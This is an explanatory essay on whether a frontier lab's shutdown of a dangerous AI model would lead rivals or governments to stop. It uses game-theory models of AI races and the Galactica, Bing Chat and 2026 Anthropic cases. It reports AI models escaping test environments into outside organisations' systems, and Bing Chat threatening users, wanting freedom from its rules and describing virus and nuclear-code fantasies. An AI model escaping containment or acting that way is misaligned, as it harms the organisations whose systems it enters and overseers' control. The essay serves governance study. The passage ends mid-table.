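# Whether one lab's shutdown of a dangerous AI model would lead rivals or governments to stop

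## How one lab's shutdown could influence others, and what counts as stopping

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time and compete for the same customers. A rival is another developer that could offer a comparable model within months. Two frontier developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), have warned the public about serious risks from AI and have slowed some of their own work because of them. People on both sides of the argument about those risks often assume that if one company switched off a model it found too dangerous to run, other companies or governments would stop too. Whether they would is an open question, but by the end of 2026 companies and governments had made enough decisions of this kind to test the assumption.

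### The step that "just switch it off" skips

No single button can turn off a strong AI system, because it runs across many computers at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) contrasts this with President Trump's remark that year that we "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear," a version of the common claim that people can always turn a dangerous system off. OpenAI has staff who must pause a suspicious AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. A full shutdown can also require more than one firm. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* points out that Microsoft runs its own service on OpenAI's GPT-4,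 so both companies would have to shut it down.

Even if engineers solve all of that, each of these tools will work only on the systems of the company that operates it. If OpenAI switched off a dangerous model tomorrow, every other developer could carry on, and one a few months behind might soon build a model that is just as capable and dangerous.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish acute risk mitigation, which deals with one rogue system or project, from a Halt, which is a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. They want governments to build in advance the legal and technical means that would make a Halt possible. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. Many people reject that forecast, but the distinction does not depend on it. Without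 the means for a Halt, anyone who relies on one lab's shutdown to stop dangerous development elsewhere is relying on other developers to follow by choice, or on governments to make them.

### Four kinds of stopping

Journalists tend to use the word "pause" for quite different acts, which makes it easy to overstate what a company has given up.

- In a shutdown, or withdrawal, a developer switches off, or takes back from users, a model that was already running or released. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).
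- In a release hold, a developer keeps a finished model from the public, wholly or for a time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company could have launched just before ChatGPT did and chose to release later, partly for fear of starting a race.
- Under staged access, a developer gives a model first, or only, to selected users under extra conditions. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to a small group of partners whom the US government had approved, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).
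- In a training pause, a developer stops or delays making new models while existing ones stay in use. Anthropic has put off the pretraining of its next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported; pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

A company can withdraw a model, pause training or restrict a model's use without doing the other two. It may withdraw a model and keep training the successor, or pause training and keep selling its existing models. In 2023, Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its Bing Chat chatbot but kept it running.

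What rivals learn from a shutdown also depends on who made the decision. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a White House directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. A rival watching that shutdown learned what the government feared, but little about what Anthropic thought of its models.

### How a shutdown could move others

Developers build their models by similar methods, so a fault that leads one company to switch off a model may well be present in other companies' models. The clearest recent example of this kind of influence began on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI revealed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records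 of 141,006 test runs two days later and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

Anthropic says it did its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, so the causal link is unusually clear. But Anthropic was responding to a fault that OpenAI had made public. A developer that shut down a model without saying why would give rivals very little to look for.

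A shutdown can also show rivals that someone else has stopped. Developers often defend their pace by saying that if they slowed down, others would not. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a company closed and said publicly that its technology was too dangerous, it would be harder to claim that coordination is impossible. The essay's answer to whether rivals would then slow down together, or good regulation would follow, is "Probably not", but it argues that closing would still do more good than racing ahead with some safety research on the side. Barnett and Scher make a similar argument about countries. They say an American halt would be believable because it would require a sacrifice, and that it would buy time for talks, but they do not expect it to hold for long alone because other nations would catch up. Much depends on whether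 a rival gains more by matching a stop or by exploiting it.

The staff, customers, investors and insurers a developer depends on can also take one company's conduct as a standard and demand it of the rest. The best-known version of this idea is the "race to the top", which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice X. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in X, "almost without fail". He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

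This is Amodei's account of his own company, and he names neither the practices nor the firms that copied them. Fortune (2024) reported independently that a reputation for safety was helping AI companies attract staff, but only Amodei's word supports the claim that rival firms changed in response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite its practices whatever their real motives, giving rivals a false impression of how much those practices matter. His larger complaint is that Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI, and so draws others into that race as well as the one on safety. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that a company has a stronger pull on others when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

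That concession counts against extending the idea to shutdowns. While a developer's best model is switched off, the developer loses some of the lead that made its example influential, whereas a company can adopt X while it goes on selling. Amodei himself calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His evidence, taken at face value, is about safeguards spreading, and it is of little help in judging whether shutdowns would spread too. He does not mention insurers. An insurer could in principle refuse to cover a model with a fault that had led another company to withdraw its own, but Barnett and Scher still list the role of insurance and liability among their open questions.

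Governments may respond too, because a shutdown gives them both a reason and an occasion to act. A company that gives up revenue over a danger in its own product is harder to dismiss than an outside critic. Hopes for such a response usually involve a warning shot, which is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that people expect or hope will change behaviour. Barnett and Scher's examples include a small-scale disaster and a failed attempt by an AI to do something its makers never wanted. They also note that evidence that convinces some people does not convince others.

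*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to artificial general intelligence, uses "warning shot" more narrowly, to mean a limited disaster. In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when each compares leading with following, and a warning shot alone barely changes the race. It matters only if it is severe enough to bring in new rules, such as liability, that change what the racers stand to gain or lose. This result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which may not be true of the AI market. If the result is roughly right, a warning shot affects the race mainly through governments.

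A warning shot and a shutdown can each occur without the other. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay. When a company shuts down a model after an incident, it is hard to tell whether the incident or the shutdown influenced rivals and governments.

### What works against it

Customers of a withdrawn model still have work to do, so they may switch to a rival's. While Fable 5 was off, Fortune (2026) compared it with V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V4 Pro cost $3.48 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), against $50 for Fable 5. It was weaker, since DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the best models, but it was available. On July 12, after Fable 5 had returned, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because of uncertainty about access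 to Fable. This is one informed observer's impression, and he gave no count of users who switched.

Customers can also push directly for a model's return. Within days of the June shutdown, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some at Google, which sells its own models, asked the administration to lift its ban, Bloomberg Government reported. Their letter said the ban had taken "the best models away from defenders". Any argument that customers will demand caution needs to account for this kind of pressure.

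A rival may also decide that the fault was the other company's. In the account of its July review, Anthropic commended OpenAI for its openness, then listed how its own incidents differed. It said they were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's aims depart from what its makers intended. That may be fair, and Anthropic also said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. But a company that has not looked for breaches of its own will find it easier to make this distinction than one that has just found some. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a warning shot even speeds up the race when a player rates its own prospects above its rival's.

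Finally, rivals may doubt that the stop is real or that it will last. Anthropic has publicly explained its training delay at length, but smaller-scale internal research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check how much. The Fable 5 shutdown was total, but it had ended by July 1, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Info-Tech Research Group put its length at 19 days. A rival that expects a competitor back within the month has little reason to change its own plans. People may also doubt a lab's motives. One commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* predicted that if any company other than OpenAI or Anthropic closed, most people would think it was losing money and looking for an excuse.

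### Grading the response

The response scale grades how far others followed a shutdown, by how much they gave up.

| Grade | What others did | What still continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Everything |
| 1 | Statements only | Everything |
| 2 | Copied a fix or safeguard | Sales and training, with the fix in place |
| 3 | Held back or withdrew a comparable product | Training of new models |
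| 4 | Paused training | Use of existing models |
| 5 | Adopted a binding rule on all developers | Whatever the rule permits |

The order reflects how much others stopped doing, not how much safer the world became. A good fix that every developer copies could prevent more harm than a brief training pause at one of them. A binding rule ranks highest because it reaches developers who would never have volunteered. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this the adoption problem: pressure to be safer does not ensure that everyone acts safely. Amodei agrees, writing in his November essay that only law can secure wide compliance.

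A grade means little without three checks: whether the others acted because of the shutdown, whether they would have acted anyway, and how long their response lasted. A claim about safety policies, which involved no shutdown, shows why the first two are needed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as models become more dangerous, and that within a few months the other companies "all followed suit". That would be a clear grade 2, but *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic's. Meta also says the framework is in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledges it signed in May 2024. So Meta had another reason to act, and Anthropic's example was at most one influence among several. That example may have helped shape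 the pledges, but Meta's document doesn't show whether it did.

Duration needs a separate check because the scale doesn't measure it. A rival that holds a model back for three weeks and a rival that cancels one permanently both score 3. Barnett and Scher have in mind a moratorium of years or decades, while Anthropic has so far committed to a training delay of about six weeks, which Amodei says he will extend if the security work is not far enough along by January.

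## What game theory says a rival should do when one lab stops

When one lab stops, a rival's best reply depends on how much it would earn by carrying on, how much it fears a catastrophe, and whether it expects the other lab to stay stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to separate these factors. It can show what Google DeepMind would have to believe for stopping to make sense after OpenAI switched off a model, but it can't predict what DeepMind would do.

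The most common argument for continuing is that if we don't build it, another lab or China will. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. The main alternative is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues.

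Some of the lab leaders who would make this choice describe it as an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so" (recounted in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh 2026). Amodei agreed. Neither man risked anything by saying so, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

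### Two labs and some invented numbers

Suppose there are only two labs, and each can either continue or stop, which here means switching off its most dangerous model and building no successor. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. If both labs stop or both continue, they split the market and each gets 6. If only one continues, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if one lab continues and 20% if both do, and each lab loses L in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. The last three columns give a lab's average payoff, including that risk.

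| What the labs do | Without a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | L = 20 | L = 50 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| This lab continues alone | 10 | 15% | 7 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Both continue | 6 | 20% | 2 | −4 | −14 |
| This lab stops alone | 2 | 15% | −1 | −5.5 | −13 |

At L = 20 the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other lab has stopped, a lab gets 7 by continuing and 6 by stopping. If the other lab is continuing, a lab gets 2 by continuing and −1 by stopping. Continuing is better in both cases, so both labs continue and get 2 each, when they would get 6 each if both stopped.

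At L = 50 the same labs are in an assurance game. A lab now does better by stopping if its rival has stopped (6 against 2.5) and by continuing if its rival is still going (−4 against −5.5). So it has to guess q, the chance that the other lab stays stopped. The expected payoff is 6q − 5.5(1 − q) for stopping and 2.5q − 4(1 − q) for continuing, so stopping is better when q is above 30%.

A lab does better by stopping when q, its estimate of the probability that the other lab will stop, is greater than 40/L − ½. If L is 40, it needs to be more than 50% sure that the other lab will stop. If L is below about 27, stopping is not its best choice even if it is certain the other lab will stop. If L is above 80, stopping is best whatever the other lab does.

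A shutdown can therefore affect a rival in two ways, by changing what the rival thinks a catastrophe would cost and by changing its belief that the other lab has really stopped. Often both must change. Take a rival that puts L at 20 and sees only a 10% chance that the other lab will stay stopped. A shutdown that convinces it the other lab is out for good, but teaches it nothing about the danger, leaves it continuing, because at L = 20 certainty isn't enough. Evidence that raises its estimate of L to 50 also leaves it continuing if it still puts the chance at 10%, because it now needs 30%. Only a shutdown that does both would bring it to stop. (Evidence that a catastrophe is likelier than the rival had thought works like a higher L. Doubling both percentages in the table has the same effect on the choice as doubling L.)

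The withdrawal of Fable 5, which the government ordered and which lasted less than three weeks, did poorly on both counts.

### A third developer that never stops

The easiest way to overturn this result is to add a third developer that always continues. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if one developer continues, 20% if two do and 25% if all three do. The two labs' earnings stay as they were, an assumption that favors stopping, since in reality the third developer would take some of their customers.

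At L = 50, each lab now gets −1.5 if both stop and −6.5 if both continue. If only one stops, it gets −8 and the other gets 0. The assurance game has turned back into a prisoner's dilemma. Before, the last lab to stop cut the risk from 15% to zero. Now a lab that stops cuts the risk by only 5 percentage points, whatever the other lab does, and gives up 4 in earnings. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if L is above 80, and the other lab's shutdown no longer changes the decision at any value of L.

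The more dangerous the third developer's own models are, the more it weakens the case for stopping. Suppose instead that it is well behind, so that the chance of catastrophe is 5% when it runs alone, and still 15% when one leading lab is also running and 20% when both are. At L = 50 the two leading labs are still in an assurance game, but each must now be more than 60% sure that the other will stop, up from 30%. If the laggard's own risk rises above 7%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

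*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were probably far from the frontier, and the arithmetic above implies that a careless developer far behind matters much less than one a few months behind.

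### Following a stop over time

The table treats the decision as a single choice that both labs make at once. The economists Fudenberg and Koh instead model two firms that keep scaling up their technology, either of which can stop for good at any moment. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Scaling also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how far the leader has scaled. The danger comes from developing the technology, so a firm that stops keeps selling what it has already built. A stop in this model is therefore closer to a training pause than to a shutdown, and costs the firm less than a shutdown would.

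A firm whose rival has stopped keeps scaling as long as the percentage gain in profit from a little more scaling exceeds the chance that it will set off the disaster. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the point where a firm wouldn't go further even if it expected its rival to stand still. But if a very cautious firm stops well before that point, its rival will continue alone for a time before stopping too, because it faces a weaker competitor and the risk is still worth taking.

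Much of this depends on the rival noticing the stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for too long before the other responded. With quicker news, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and waits for confirmation. In their last version, each firm also suspects that the other might never stop under any circumstances. With enough of that suspicion, both race until disaster, even if both are willing to stop. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other.

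This bears on partial stops such as Anthropic's training delay, which a rival may know about without knowing how much has really stopped.

### Why Tan expects warning shots to fail

David Tan, a finance scholar, reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. His two players are states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the mental work people do. The player that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S, close to zero in Tan's account. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. More time on safety research raises π. The payoffs are:

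- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys first if leading has a higher payoff than following. Both payoffs include the same disaster term, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The player therefore deploys once V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), and the size of the disaster, D, has no effect on the choice.

In another invented example, I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 100. Each player will deploy as soon as V is above 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. If V is 20, the leader expects −14 and the follower expects −20, so each player rushes to lead despite the expected loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D to 200 leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 62.5, so the region widens as the danger grows.

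A warning shot raises the players' estimate of D, which doesn't slow them by itself and can speed them up. Suppose a player puts its own chance of a safe result at 80% and its rival's at 75%. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium, because it prevents a more dangerous launch by the rival. With D at 100, this player deploys once V is above 6.25. With D at 200, it deploys at any positive V, so it deploys more readily when it expects a worse catastrophe. Tan reads public remarks by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as versions of this reasoning. A shutdown could feed the same belief if rivals took it as proof that the other lab was careless and would return.

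Tan thinks the payoffs cause the race, so he proposes remedies that change them and expects little from voluntary pause agreements, which leave them unchanged. Under one remedy, private liability, a developer would put money into a catastrophe bond or an escrow account before deploying, and would lose it if it deployed without independent safety certification, even if nothing went wrong. Only the leader pays this, so it doesn't cancel out. The right amount is 2D, because a planner who cared about both players would count the disaster twice. In the example that is 200, which raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5.

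The other remedy is to share the prize, through something like a "windfall clause" that requires the winner to hand over part of its gains. If the follower were guaranteed 40% of the value, the threshold in the example would also be 62.5. With an equal split, nobody would gain by being first.

Tan admits that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability suits smaller disasters, where smaller deposits would still help. He also wants prize-sharing, because a developer might forfeit its deposit in return for dominating the world.

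D cancels out of Tan's comparison because each player chooses between leading and following, so somebody always deploys. The top row of the two-lab table includes an option in which nobody deploys. If the chance of catastrophe in that table were 15% whether one lab continued or both did, L would cancel out of the decision of a lab whose rival was continuing, as D does for Tan. L would still matter to a lab whose rival had stopped, because that lab could bring the chance down to zero by stopping too.

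### When restraint can hold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, allow for mutual restraint and get a different answer. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of being first.

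The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger than the shared cost c. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 16, so restraint can hold once c is above 16.

A high cost makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. Mutual acceleration remains just as stable, and in every version that Abraham and colleagues study, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. They conclude that cooperation needs some way to verify what the other side is doing. They also consider a longer game in which the countries choose again each round and AGI may arrive. Cooperation is easier in that game when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to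 arrive soon, partly because each side can punish cheating later. If AGI looks imminent, the threat of later punishment does little to deter cheating. "Baseline" in their model still means development, so their result is about slowing down and applies less to switching anything off.

Most of the disagreement with Tan comes from two assumptions. He assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, whereas A and B can be any distance apart in the RAND model. This matters less than it seems to, because a big enough gap between A and B also produces a prisoner's dilemma in the RAND model, and a big enough S removes the rush to deploy in Tan's. The more important difference is timing. Tan himself says that Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race begins, when each side can still choose restraint, while he describes a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given.

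A real shutdown falls somewhere between the two models. The AI companies are already racing, but if one of the leaders stopped, visibly and for a long time, its closest rival could no longer assume that the leader would keep accelerating. The RAND model would then fit that pair better, though Tan's would fit better if a third developer were close behind. The market for AI models doesn't look much like winner-takes-all, since customers could turn to DeepSeek's model while Fable 5 was off. Tan would reply that AGI will be different from today's products, and nobody can yet check that.

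Other writers also dispute that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, because the assumptions that would motivate racing also make the race extremely dangerous for whoever joins it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that people who favour racing overestimate its benefits and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends RAND's models to include risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. The outcome depends on how large the labs' leaders believe the danger to be, which these papers do not establish.

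### Knowing how close the rival is

So far more information has mostly helped, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that it can also do harm. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a disaster is more likely the less safety that team kept. The outcome also depends on how much capability counts relative to risk-taking, and on enmity, which is how much a team would mind another team's success.

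"Racing to the Precipice" calculates the risk of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, when each knows only its own, and when everybody knows everybody's. For two teams with the greatest enmity the model allows, and with capability mattering a fair amount (a value of 2 on the paper's scale), the risk is zero with no information, 33% when teams know only their own capability, and 42% when everything is public. With five teams, the no-information risk rises from zero to 60%.

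When capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends on its lead. A leader that is far enough ahead can take full precautions, because the second team couldn't catch it even by skipping them. If the second team is close, the leader takes fewer precautions to stay in front. This suggests a risk of temporary stops that Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss. If rivals narrow the gap while a leading lab pauses for a few months, the race may resume with less caution than before.

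But when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. The no-information case is also hard to imagine among companies that publish test scores. Tan argues that a leader that can see its rival is years from deploying has time for safety work, but a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

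This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Koh, because firms in their model learn whether a rival has stopped, while teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how strong their rivals are. A lab that shuts down a model will probably reveal some of both, since its explanation of why the model was too dangerous to run would also show competitors roughly what the model could do.

### Experiments with human players

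People don't always behave as these models assume, and the experimental evidence is thin. The best evidence is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which recruited 338 people online and paired them as competing companies. Its design follows earlier models such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and costs more.

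Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent got 2.4, and the opponent got 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, each got 2, and if both chose Safe, each got 1. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, far more than a player could earn from the rounds of an average game. But a winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. Always playing Unsafe carried the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

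The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum risk would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The opponent's last move did predict players' choices. Among players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players also tended to choose Unsafe more when they were behind, the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for this was weaker. The effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

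Players were also more likely to switch to Safe when their opponent had been Safe, which is encouraging for the question of shutdowns. But this is weak evidence for several reasons. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that the association may not be causal. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the danger in most of the models above is shared. Two players who both chose Unsafe earned more in each round than two who both chose Safe. Players could also only choose how fast to go, and had no option to stop.

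Role-playing exercises let people do more but don't produce measurements. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of a game called Intelligence Rising, with 12 players drawn from former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had tried to hold China back by blocking all chip exports to it. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The team had tried to make its rival stop without stopping itself, and the contest became more dangerous. But the moderator set those odds, so the outcome reflects the organisers' expectations as well as the players' choices.

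## Galactica and Bing Chat, 2022–2023

The first real cases come from the months around the launch of ChatGPT, when language models (systems trained to predict the next words of a text) went from research projects to products with millions of users. In November 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, withdrew the public demo of a model called Galactica after three days. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that threatened some of its testers, but never shut it down. Galactica is therefore evidence of how rivals respond to a withdrawal, and Bing Chat only of how they respond to an alarming incident.

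### Three days of Galactica

Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, on November 15, 2022. It was trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta offered a public web demo as a tool for summarising research, solving equations and writing articles. Scientists soon found that it made things up. Vice reported that it cited nonexistent papers under real researchers' names, and that it returned nothing for queries such as "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters. Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems wrote that its answers were wrong or biased "but sounded right and authoritative". Meta took the demo down on November 17.

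Meta withdrew only Galactica's demo. It said that it had "paused the demo for now" and that researchers could still get the models. The Conversation noted that the code was still available for anyone to use. Meta did not say that Galactica was dangerous. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that it was no longer possible to "have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" A year later, Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company had wanted to make sure the demo misled nobody, and that it had "probably misjudged" what people would expect of a research project.

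Galactica's main fault, inventing facts, was common to all language models of the time, and Pineau maintains that Galactica did it less than others because of its scientific training. Other developers could still easily blame the episode on carelessness at Meta. Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, later said something close to that. In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, he wrote that his team of eight was overstretched and had put out a demo of a base model (one without the later training that teaches a model how to respond to users) "without checks".

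OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, thirteen days after Meta took down its Galactica demo. In the announcement, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and called the problem "challenging" to fix. Thirteen days left little time to change a launch, so the timing alone doesn't establish that OpenAI considered Galactica's shutdown and dismissed it. A shutdown might influence rivals by alerting them to a fault in their own models, but that effect is limited if they already know about the fault and launch anyway, as OpenAI did. VentureBeat reported that an estimated 100 million people a month were using ChatGPT within two months.

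Meta was the developer that became more careful. In January 2023 Fortune (2023) noted that Meta had recently said little about putting generative AI into its products. When Meta released its next model, Llama, in February, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. LeCun explained that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". A week later somebody posted a download link for Llama on the message board 4chan. In July, after about eight months of caution, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

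In MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022), the computer scientist Chirag Shah predicted that big companies would keep releasing such systems, partly because they feel that they must, "otherwise someone else might".

### Bing Chat and the cap on conversations

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. On February 7, 2023, it announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and opened it to a limited group of testers. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that Microsoft was racing to get ahead of Google.

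Within days, testers were publishing conversations that had gone badly wrong, many of which Mowshowitz (2023) collected in *AI #1*. The chatbot told Marvin von Hagen, who had posted its hidden instructions on Twitter, that its rules were "more important than not harming you". The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded a threat against him that then vanished from the screen. In a long exchange with O'Brien, the chatbot compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. O'Brien told NPR, in *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, that he knew it could not think or feel but still found the hostility unsettling.

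*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) recounts the best-known conversation, which took place on February 14. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that they hide. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free of Microsoft's rules and to be alive. When Roose pressed further, it described fantasies about engineering a virus and stealing nuclear access codes, which a safety filter deleted. Later it gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose admitted that he had deliberately pushed it. He wrote that in a film, this would be the point where an engineer ran to the servers to "pull the plug".

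Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose's conversation with Bing Chat was "part of the learning process" and that the company might try limiting the length of chats. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that 71% of testers had given the AI's answers a thumbs up, and that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke responses outside "our designed tone". It added that most users would not run into the problem.

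On February 17, the day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was limiting users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. Mowshowitz suspected that the daily limit might be as much about saving money as about safety. The five-turn cap did remove most of the strange conversations, because they needed more turns to develop.

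Microsoft then gradually relaxed the cap. Within days, after a backlash on social media, it raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 per day and said it wanted to bring longer chats back (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). In March it raised them to 10 and 120, then to 15 and 150, and on June 1 to 30 and 300 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023). Microsoft also kept adding users, and put the chatbot on smartphones five days after imposing the cap (O'Brien, *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.*, 2023). In March Bing passed 100 million daily users, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* attributed much of that growth to the chatbot.

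Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, argued at the time that Microsoft's failure to shut down Bing Chat showed "what intense pressure there must be from the top." In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, Gwern guessed that Microsoft had hurriedly adapted an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, to release it before Google announced a chatbot. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4. Gwern's account of the managers' motives was an outsider's inference, though it fits what the company did.

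### What rivals released in the meantime

| Date in 2023 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Google | Announced its chatbot, Bard, and gave it to selected testers |
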